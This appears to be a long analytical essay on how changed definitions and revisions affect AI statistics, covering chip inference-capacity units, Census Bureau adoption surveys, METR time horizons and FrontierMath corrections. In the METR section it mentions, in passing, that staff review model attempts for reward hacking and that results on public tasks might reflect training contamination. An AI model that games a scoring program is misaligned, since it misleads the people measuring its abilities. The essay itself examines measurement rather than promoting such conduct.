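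The choice of unit greatly affects some comparisons. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that Nvidia's GB300 provides about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 when running AI agents, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP per second. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system, which links 72 chips, provides about 1.9 times as much capacity per chip as a system that links chips of the same generation in groups of eight.

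Applied to chip sales, the index gives much faster growth. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in 8-bit operations. The two figures are connected by a simple identity:

growth in inference capacity = growth in FLOP per second × growth in inference capacity per FLOP per second

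Since 4.6 / 2.6 = 1.77, the average chip in the stock became 77% better at inference for a given peak speed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the world starts the year with 100 units of computing power, 62 from H100s and 38 from GB300s, and buyers then add 160 units, all GB300s. Computing power rises from 100 to 260, or 2.6 times. By Epoch's estimates, a GB300 has ten times as much inference capacity per unit of computing power as an H100 (25 / 2.5), so inference capacity rises from 62 + 380 = 442 to 62 + 1,980 = 2,042, or 4.6 times.

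The example also shows why 4.6 is a poor rate to extrapolate. Once nearly all the chips in use are GB300s, adding more raises inference capacity and FLOP by the same percentage. Inference capacity can keep growing faster only if later chips provide more of it per FLOP than the GB300 does.

The 2.6 figure is better for measuring how much arithmetic the world's chips could do at full speed, and the 4.6 figure is better for estimating how many AI agents they could run, although it depends on the workload that Epoch chose to model. Capacity also depends on how slow a reply users will accept. In test results that Nexithon Technologies reports for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, total output was about 49,000 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and about 800 with five. However, each user received only 32 tokens per second with 1,536 requests, compared with 161 with five.

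Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and each H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41. Epoch estimated a 25-fold lead for the GB300 over the H100. One would expect a smaller lead over the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Per megawatt, the GB300's lead over the H200 in the benchmark Wccftech reported was 24-fold.

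Storage and software also affect how much output a chip produces. Nexithon Technologies reports that the companies WEKA and Nebius tested a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and got 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour after adding shared storage for earlier parts of each session. A count of chips would not capture that gain, whatever the unit. If Epoch updates its workload to keep up with how people use AI, it will also have to recalculate earlier years, or the growth rate will reflect both better hardware and the changed definition.

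Publishing the steps behind an estimate makes such recalculation easier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a series, launched in September, on the computing power that five leading AI developers use. Epoch publishes the series with 90% intervals and every intermediate quantity, so outsiders can change an assumption they disagree with and recalculate the estimates.

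## Reworded questions: surveys of AI adoption

When Epoch AI changes a definition, it can usually recalculate older estimates from the inputs it has kept. A statistical office that rewords a survey question can't recalculate its earlier results, because the firms it surveyed answered the old question.

### The Census Bureau's two questions

From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked firms in the BTOS whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Since 17 November 2025 it has asked whether they used AI "in any of its business functions". The rest of the question stayed the same, including the examples of AI, such as machine learning and voice recognition, and the answer choices of yes, no and do not know (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025). The Bureau made the same change to a companion question about expected AI use in the next six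 months.

The original wording was deliberately narrow. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) accepted that firms might not report incidental use or AI built into software they had bought, and argued that the answers therefore reflected "more direct and significant use". The Bureau had tested the question in interviews in the summer of 2023. Most people understood it, and their most common difficulty was deciding what counted as AI.

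Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) quotes a Bureau document explaining the change. In later interviews, some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned that they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management. The second group had answered correctly, since those uses are not production, but the first group might have been using AI in the way the Bureau wanted to count. The old question was therefore narrower than many readers of the statistics assumed and harder to answer than the first tests had suggested.

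The jump from 10% to 17.3% varied widely by industry. Allen reports an increase of 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, in manufacturing, and of 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services such as law and consulting. These figures imply that manufacturing rose from about 4.7% to 12.2%, and professional services from about 22.6% to 33.2%. Much of what a consultancy does with AI is part of the service it sells, whereas a factory that uses AI to write advertisements is not using it in production. Professional services firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one, so no single linking factor could convert the old figures into new ones for both industries.

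The new wording also makes adoption appear to grow faster in percentage points but slower in percentage terms. The rate had reached 19.8% by early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau. That is a gain of 2.5 points in 22 weeks, or about 6 points a year, compared with 3.9 points in the last year of the old series. But percentage growth fell from 68% a year to a little under 40%, because the new series starts from a higher level. Sampling noise also makes the newer pace uncertain.

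### A gap instead of an overlap

The Census Bureau has published no round in which it used both wordings. The federal government shut down from 1 October to 13 November 2025, and the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists three missing rounds, covering 6 October to 16 November. When collection resumed, the Bureau used the new question. It did not change its sampling or weighting, so neither caused the jump.

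The shutdown probably did not prevent a planned overlap between the old and new wordings. The questionnaire that the Bureau revised on 23 July, more than two months before the shutdown, contained only the new wording.

The old series offers a rough substitute for an overlap because the Bureau also asked firms whether they expected to use AI within six months. Goldschlag compared the share that expected to use it with the share that reported using it six months later, and found that the expectations predicted later use well. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 about 11% of firms expected to use AI within six months, or by November. If firms were right again, the old question would have given about 11% in November, and the rewording would account for roughly 6 of the 7.3 points. This estimate assumes that nothing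 unexpected happened to adoption over the summer and autumn.

A second possible way to link results from the old and new questions is the AI supplement, a set of questions that the Bureau added from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. About 117,000 firms answered questions about 15 business functions, including "production of goods" and "provision of services, products, or merchandise". Researchers with access to the individual answers could count the firms that said yes to either, which would be close to what the old question measured.

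The supplement, though, covers the past six months instead of two weeks, so it should pick up more occasional users. A list of functions also reminds people of uses that a single general question might not. If the combined figure came out near 10%, the agreement could be a coincidence.

The Bureau's first AI supplement, which ran from December 2023 to February 2024, doesn't fill the gap. It accompanied the old core question but listed types of AI technology. The Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) explains that the second supplement replaced that list with new questions, including one on business functions. A researcher who compared the two supplements would therefore encounter another redefinition.

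The Bureau may already have better evidence. It drew its current sample in July 2025 and contacts each firm every 12 weeks, so some firms must have answered the old question in the summer and the new one in the winter. Comparing their answers would show how many switched from no to yes, and in which industries. If adoption kept growing at its old pace, it would rise only about one percentage point in 12 weeks, so most of any larger increase would come from the wording.

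Analysts mostly treat the results as two series. Allen calls the older one the "legacy" series, and Goldschlag plots them as separate lines. But labels can be out of date. A poster for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* mentions the revised wording in its text, but the note to its chart of AI use over time still defines use as "producing goods or services".

### A prediction from Europe

European data offer another way to estimate the effect of the wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the BTOS with a survey that Eurostat coordinates in 32 countries. European firms see a list of eight AI technologies and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose, and what they use AI for. Only about 21% of AI-using firms in the EU use it in production processes, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organizing business processes.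 Use for any purpose is therefore about five times as common as use in production.

The economists applied this relationship to the United States. In early 2025 the BTOS rate for production was about 7%, which implied that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose. The 10% measured in October implied 45.4%. A few weeks later the Bureau asked about AI use in any business function, and the rate was 17%.

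The prediction was right about the direction but more than two and a half times too high. Broadening the question multiplied the American rate by about 1.7, not 5. The St. Louis Fed considers two explanations for the difference. One is that the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which tend to use AI less, but excluding them from the BTOS too has little effect. The economists put more weight on the other explanation, the form of the question. A firm that doesn't think of itself as using "AI" may still report using speech recognition or text generation when it sees them on a list. Both of the Bureau's supplements included more detailed lists and produced higher rates than the core question.

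Alternatively, the European ratio may never have applied to the old American question. In Europe, "production processes" is one item on a list, so a firm that uses AI only for marketing can tick marketing and leave production blank. American firms had no such alternative, so some may have said yes to "producing goods or services" because they used AI somewhere in the business. Service firms especially could reasonably have counted much of their work as production. If so, the old BTOS rate already included many uses that the European survey would have put in other categories, and multiplying it by five counted them again.

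The October prediction also required extrapolation. Even at 7%, the American rate for production was higher than that of every European country except Austria and Sweden.

Researchers had drawn conclusions from the low American figures. Bonney and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2024 that generative AI had not yet led to an "explosion" of use among businesses. According to the St. Louis Fed, researchers in several early papers took the low rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and asked why workers were so far ahead of their employers. Surveys at the time found that 35% to 40% of workers used AI on the job, while the BTOS put adoption at 5% to 7% of firms. The economists now think this disconnect was "mostly illusory".

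That may go too far, because the new question closed only part of the gap, and the European prediction that would have accounted for the rest failed its first test. Counting workers instead of firms closes more of the gap, but not all of it.

### From 10% to 78%

Within a few months of each other, American surveys and payment data produced the following figures:

| Result | What it counts | Date | Source |
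|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | Goldschlag |
| 17.3% | Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 | Goldschlag |
| 23% | Firms whose workers use AI in work tasks | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| 32% | Share of employment at firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
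| 41% | Workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | Allen |
| 46.6% | Businesses paying for AI, in Ramp's data | December 2025 | Ramp |
| 54% | Share of the labour force at firms using large language models | November 2025 | Allen |
| 78% | Share of the labour force at firms using any AI | November 2025 | Allen |

Weighting by employment has a large effect because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56.2% of the employees. Suppose 37% of these firms use AI, as the BTOS found in spring 2026, and 17% of all smaller firms do. Then:

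share of firms = 0.009 × 37% + 0.991 × 17% = 17.2%

share of employment = 0.562 × 37% + 0.438 × 17% = 28.2%

The same firms with the same answers give 17% or 28%, depending on whether each firm counts once or in proportion to its staff.

Even asking about AI use in "any business function" misses some use. In the supplement, the Bureau separately asked whether employees had used AI to help with tasks such as writing emails or summarizing documents. The share of firms reporting such use was 23%, compared with 18% reporting use in a business function over the same period. Some respondents evidently do not count an employee's use of a chatbot as the firm's use of AI.

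Weighting by employment raises the 23% to 41%, the same as the share of workers who report using generative AI. The first figure should be clearly higher, because it includes everyone who works at a firm where someone uses AI, while the second includes only workers who use it themselves. The two surveys cover somewhat different workers, and the BTOS leaves out public administration, but these differences are unlikely to fully explain why the figures match. Either firms still underreport AI use or workers overreport it.

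The highest figure in the table comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It reported that 69% of firms used AI. The American figure was 78%, 46 points above the BTOS rate even when both are weighted by employment.

The range of technologies explains some of the difference. The executives' survey covered robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as language models, and the American figure drops to 54% for language models alone. Yotzov and colleagues also argue that senior executives know best what their firms do. A junior employee filling in the BTOS form may not know about an AI project in another department. But even if all the BTOS respondents who answered "do not know" in late 2025 were at firms that used AI, the unweighted rate would have risen from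 18% to no more than 29%. Respondents who wrongly answered "no" could raise it further, but nobody has counted them.

Executives may also exaggerate to look modern, as Allen suggests. Those who answer a central bank's monthly survey unpaid may also differ from those who don't answer. These explanations are all plausible, but the published data do not show how much each contributes.

Payment records don't depend on how a question is worded. Ramp sells expense-management software, and its AI index counts the businesses that pay for AI subscriptions and services. But Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American firms, as Goldschlag points out, and they may well be more inclined than most to buy software. The index also misses free use, and Ramp says it probably undercounts Google's Gemini, which many firms get as part of an office software package. Ramp promotes its index as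 a better measure than the government's, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Readers of a chart can miss these differences even when they are explained in the notes. Goldschlag plots estimates for 2025 ranging from 9% to 78% under the heading "Percent of Businesses Using AI". The 78% is the share of the labour force at firms that use AI, so part of the range comes from a difference in units.

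### The Annual Business Survey

Before the BTOS, the Census Bureau had also changed how it asked about AI in its Annual Business Survey. In 2018 that survey covered a list of advanced technologies, five of which researchers later classed as related to AI. Fewer than 6% of firms had used any of the five in 2017, according to Dinlersoz and colleagues. In 2019 the survey asked about "artificial intelligence" by name, and 3.2% of firms said they had used it between 2016 and 2018.

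AI use appears to fall by nearly half if these results are joined by survey year, but a real fall is implausible because both surveys cover 2017. The earlier list included voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, some of which ran on methods that few people would now call AI.

The Bureau repeated the first set of questions in 2021, after three years, and the second in 2023, after four, so an analyst can compare answers to the same questions. Even then, the comparison depends on how researchers count the answers. Goldschlag's 2023 rate includes firms that were only testing AI, but the 2019 rate does not, so these firms may account for part of the apparent rise.

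Adoption rates also depend on whether "Do not know" answers count toward the total. Researchers using the Annual Business Survey left them out, whereas the BTOS rate includes them. Leaving them out raises the BTOS rate for early 2024 from 5.4% to 6.0%. With an AI use rate of 18% and 10.5% of respondents unsure, the same adjustment would add about 2 points (18 / 0.895 = 20.1).

The effect of a definition is clearest when researchers apply two definitions to the same answers. In a 2021 Census Bureau survey of about 30,000 manufacturing plants, 23% of plants used some form of AI. Under a stricter definition, similar to the one in the Annual Business Survey, the figure was 13%.

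### The dispute over the change

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, had argued for nearly a year that the BTOS figures were too low, and welcomed the new question. Kharazian disagrees with the possible criticism that it picks up weaker uses of AI. Accounting, sales and customer service make up a large share of American work, and Kharazian expects AI to affect productivity there first.

Kharazian also reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change, because it meant starting again and losing the ability to track adoption from 2023 to 2025. Dinlersoz and colleagues, three of whom helped design the original question, don't discuss this decision, but they call repeated collections "critical" for understanding the causes and consequences of adoption. They also warn that a survey can become "locked into obsolete concepts" when technology changes quickly.

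The argument for a broader question is strong. If respondents did not think the old one applied to their business, asking it for another five years would have produced a consistent series of doubtful answers. Even so, Kharazian overstates the case in saying that the change makes the earlier data essentially worthless. The old series rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% two years later, and that growth is still informative as long as the share of firms that misunderstood the question stayed roughly constant. (It also doesn't fit Kharazian's claim that the official rate "refused to budge".)

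The narrower measure was also useful. Under the new question, a firm that builds AI into its product and one that uses it to draft emails both count as users, although AI probably matters much more to the first. Goldschlag, who worked on the original question at the Bureau, makes a similar point about a business that uses AI only to automate customer service.

The Bureau could have used both questions for a few months by sending the old wording to a random part of the sample. This would have added little work, since the supplement sent with the new question took firms about 20 minutes.

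It could still test the two wordings side by side. If one respondent in ten got the old wording, six rounds would yield about 12,000 answers, enough to measure a rate of 11% to within about 0.6 points before allowing for weighting. The test would measure how much answers to the two questions differ at the time it is run. The difference in November 2025 may have been smaller or larger, since firms have had time to find new uses for AI outside production.

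## Replaced test tasks: METR's time horizons

Unlike the Census Bureau, METR measured an overlap when it replaced part of its test in January 2026, by running some of the same AI models on both the old and new tasks. The results show how much the choice of tasks affects both a model's score and the growth rate of the series. METR has since corrected an error in its calculations and introduced a second, harder set of tasks.

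### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It hires contractors in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two successful attempts take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR thinks these lengths are probably too high, because contractors know less about the tasks than professionals know about their daily work.

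METR then connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. The model attempts each task six to eight times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Staff review attempts that look like reward hacking.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. The formula is:

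p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length at which the same curve predicts success four times in five:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In January METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. With an illustrative slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be:

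320 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 320 × 0.099 = 32 minutes

The same curve predicts success on 73% of one-hour tasks and 34% of 16-hour tasks. If the slope were 1, the 50% horizon would still be 320 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be 80 minutes.

A model's 50% success rate at its time horizon is an average over tasks, many of which it almost always completes or almost always fails. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Replacing a few tasks can therefore move a model's horizon, and running each task more times won't prevent that.

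Adding tasks to the suite can also change how much some of the old ones count. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of four, each task has a weight of a half, so the family counts as two tasks. If METR expands the family to nine, the weight of each original task falls to a third, and the family counts as three.

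### From version 1 to version 1.1

METR needed new tasks because models were improving fast and most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition, human time or both for another 53. That leaves 102 unchanged tasks, fewer than half of the new suite.

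The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the original 14, and estimated the lengths of the rest. The extra tasks still give more evidence on which long tasks models can do, and they made the results more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times.

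METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested on the original suite. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some had been so far behind the best models at their release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR tested an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before those two models were withdrawn.

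METR published both an old and a new value for seven models:

| Model | Version 1 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

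The two versions of GPT-4 now have almost the same horizon, so the gap between them in the original results probably did not reflect a real improvement.

With the new tasks, the estimated time horizons fell for the oldest models in the table and rose for the newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released about 32 months apart, the horizon rose 54-fold (5.7 doublings) on the old tasks and 91-fold (6.5 doublings) on the new ones.

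METR's fitted doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9. The doubling time is 21% shorter, so growth is 26% faster (165 / 131 = 1.26), though METR describes progress as 20% more rapid. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

Some of the change may come from the choice of models. METR fitted the old trend to more models than the new one, although the two sets mostly overlap. (The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, with old values filling in for the earliest models.)

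METR points out that the new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak reassurance, as METR partly acknowledges, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their results should agree more closely than that. Most of the new values for individual models also fall within the old intervals. The exception in the table is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new value of 3.6 minutes is below the old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

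### New software or new tasks?

METR changed its software at the same time as its tasks. It had run its tests on Vivaria, a program it built in 2023, and it moved to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. Comparing version 1 with version 1.1 gives only the combined effect, which is the problem Statistics Netherlands had with its new crime survey. To separate the two effects, METR ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. These are the time horizons in minutes:

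| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% and GPT-4o's by 35% on the old tasks, but made very little difference on the new ones. The new tasks therefore raise o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect.

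METR concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. That seems right for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it is less clear for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's time horizon falls from 9.2 minutes to about 6 minutes if only the software changes, and to about the same figure if only the tasks change.

METR also compared the models' scores task by task on the old suite. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. When METR switched to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The newer models showed no consistent direction, so the new software probably added scatter to the series without changing the trend much, though five models are too few to be sure.

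### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its calculation had included regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that is commonly used to stop a curve from following noise too closely. The penalty applied to the square of the slope β and made every curve slightly too flat. Alexander Barry of METR reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

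The error mattered most for strong models because few of METR's tasks were hard enough for them. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, and METR has to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. With a slope of 0.65, the estimate is 16.9 hours. With a slope of 0.6, success declines more slowly and the estimate is 20.2 hours. For weak models, the 50% point is among the shortest tasks, and a curve that is too flat makes the horizon too low.

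The mistake therefore raised the newest values and lowered the oldest, which made growth look too fast. METR published its 131-day doubling time before the correction. Lowering the last value by 20% would remove about a third of a doubling from the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. That would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, much less than the effect of the new tasks.

This was a revision, since the definition of a time horizon stayed the same. METR could recalculate the values from stored results without rerunning any models. But anyone who had copied the chart in February had an outdated version of the series.

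### How much depends on the formula

After finding one mistake, Barry tested other choices that METR could reasonably have made. Most of the tests focus on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In one test, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

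The reason is that METR's formula assumes a strong model almost never fails an easy task. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the chance of failing a ten-second task is about 1 in 4,300. With a slope of 0.6, it is about 1 in 150. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so a few mistakes on trivial tasks can lengthen a model's horizon.

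Barry tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve, including some that allow for occasional failures at any task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A simple method that gives every model the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. METR estimates a separate slope for each model, which apparently added more noise than information.

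The results also depend on whether METR counts its public tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained a model on those tasks, deliberately or by accident. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by at most 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time after Opus 4.5 had always failed it.

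That pattern could indicate contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of the same kind, which involve making something run faster or score higher. Barry suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Even if that is right, the leading model's horizon could drift whenever METR replaces some tasks, because so few of them can shift it by 40%.

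The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of staff or expert estimates are within a factor of 4. A task that METR lists as taking 24 hours might really take 6. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, since some tasks rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated. This would make the strongest models' 50% horizons too long.

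Barry tested this by capping task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry also added extra noise to the task lengths, measured the effect on the horizons, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the leading models' horizons should be about 30% lower, though Barry could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The doubling time seems less sensitive than the horizons, and *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human times.

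Most of these alternatives keep Opus 4.6 within its published confidence interval, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula. But nearly all of them lower the leading models' 50% horizons, so their effects are unlikely to cancel out as random errors would. If METR adopted a formula that cut the newest value by 35%, the drop would equal about 81 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A reader who did not know about the new formula could mistake the drop for a slowdown.

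### The top of the scale

By spring 2026, the best models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. None of the tasks took people more than 30 hours, and few came close. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

Above that level, the 50% point depends mainly on the shape of the curve, because too few tasks are long enough to test it directly. The notice didn't change any values, but it said that readers should stop treating differences among the top models as meaningful. Cotra had already written in March that capability levels in that range were very hard to tell apart.

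METR's page also listed recent models that had no time horizon, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR says it has limited capacity and that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. Whatever the reason for each omission, the series lacked some of the models that readers most wanted to compare. Mythos was the last model on the chart of the old suite.

### Whether equal steps are equally hard

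On METR's logarithmic chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's formula also treats the two rises as equal increases in difficulty, because METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The two Berkeley statisticians replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve f and let the data determine its shape:

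p = σ(α − β × f(log t))

Here α is the model's ability, and every model has the same β and f. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for an AI.

A model that succeeds at half of 3-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to succeed at half of 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement. GPT-4 and other models of its period have time horizons between 3 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 4 minutes to 15 in those years may have been quite a small advance.

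To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the rest. They repeated this until every family had been left out once. The flexible curve did better than a METR-style straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The curves for the strongest models barely changed, so the study gives little reason to doubt METR's recent values.

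The study also partly vindicates METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability α without converting it to minutes, then stretched and shifted the results to fit the chart's scale. The two sets of points were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's line may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even if the labels in minutes are misleading near the bottom. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the time horizons have grown exponentially.

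Nguyen and Fithian's analysis takes the human times as given. For 29% of the tasks, or about 66, the length is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid timings. These include most of the longest tasks, where an error most affects the results for today's leading models. They also warn that the relationship between length and difficulty may change again beyond 30 hours. If a new set of 50-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than the 20-hour ones, horizons would rise sharply after a modest improvement, and if they were far more difficult, progress would seem to stall.

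### The second suite

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), based on a second task suite, TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

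Some of the open-ended tasks have no automatic scoring. In one, models design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judge the designs. They considered none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

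Human judges add a new risk of drift, because their standards can change as they get used to better work. If METR's researchers become harder to impress, a model's grade could fall even though its designs are just as good. Including human-graded tasks in the time horizon calculation would also change what the series measures. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. If that is typical, a suite with more open-ended work would give the same models shorter horizons.

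*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already derived that rate from version 1.1. The new doubling time is faster than the 131 days METR had found for models released since 2023, but slower than the 89 days for those released since 2024. It is hard to say whether growth is faster than before, because the right comparison depends on the period METR used this time. Even with the same period, the difference would combine the effect of the new tasks with that of several months of new models.

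The two headline results also do not show how the second suite affected earlier values, and evidence from the first suite could support either lower or higher ones. Barry's estimate of the noise in human times suggests that Opus 4.6's 12 hours might need to be cut by about 30%, to 8.4 hours. But in January, new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and a rise of that size would take Opus 4.6 to 18.6 hours.

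The uncertainty is large compared with the progress readers might want to measure. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's new result is 3.3 times Opus 4.6's old one. The ratio would be 4.8 if Opus 4.6 were at 8.4 hours, and only 2.2 if it were at 18.6 hours. Narrowing that range requires a result for Opus 4.6 on the second suite.

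## Rescored benchmarks, capability indices and leaderboards

METR had to rerun models to learn how the new tasks changed their time horizon estimates. Many other published scores change without a new run, because someone corrects an answer key, adds tests to an index or changes the formula that turns votes into a ranking. A model can then move up or down the table even though the model itself has not changed.

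### FrontierMath's answer key

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch marks only the final answer, so a model that reasons correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong or the problem contains a mistake.

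Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and dropped another 12. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, a larger share than the review had first flagged.

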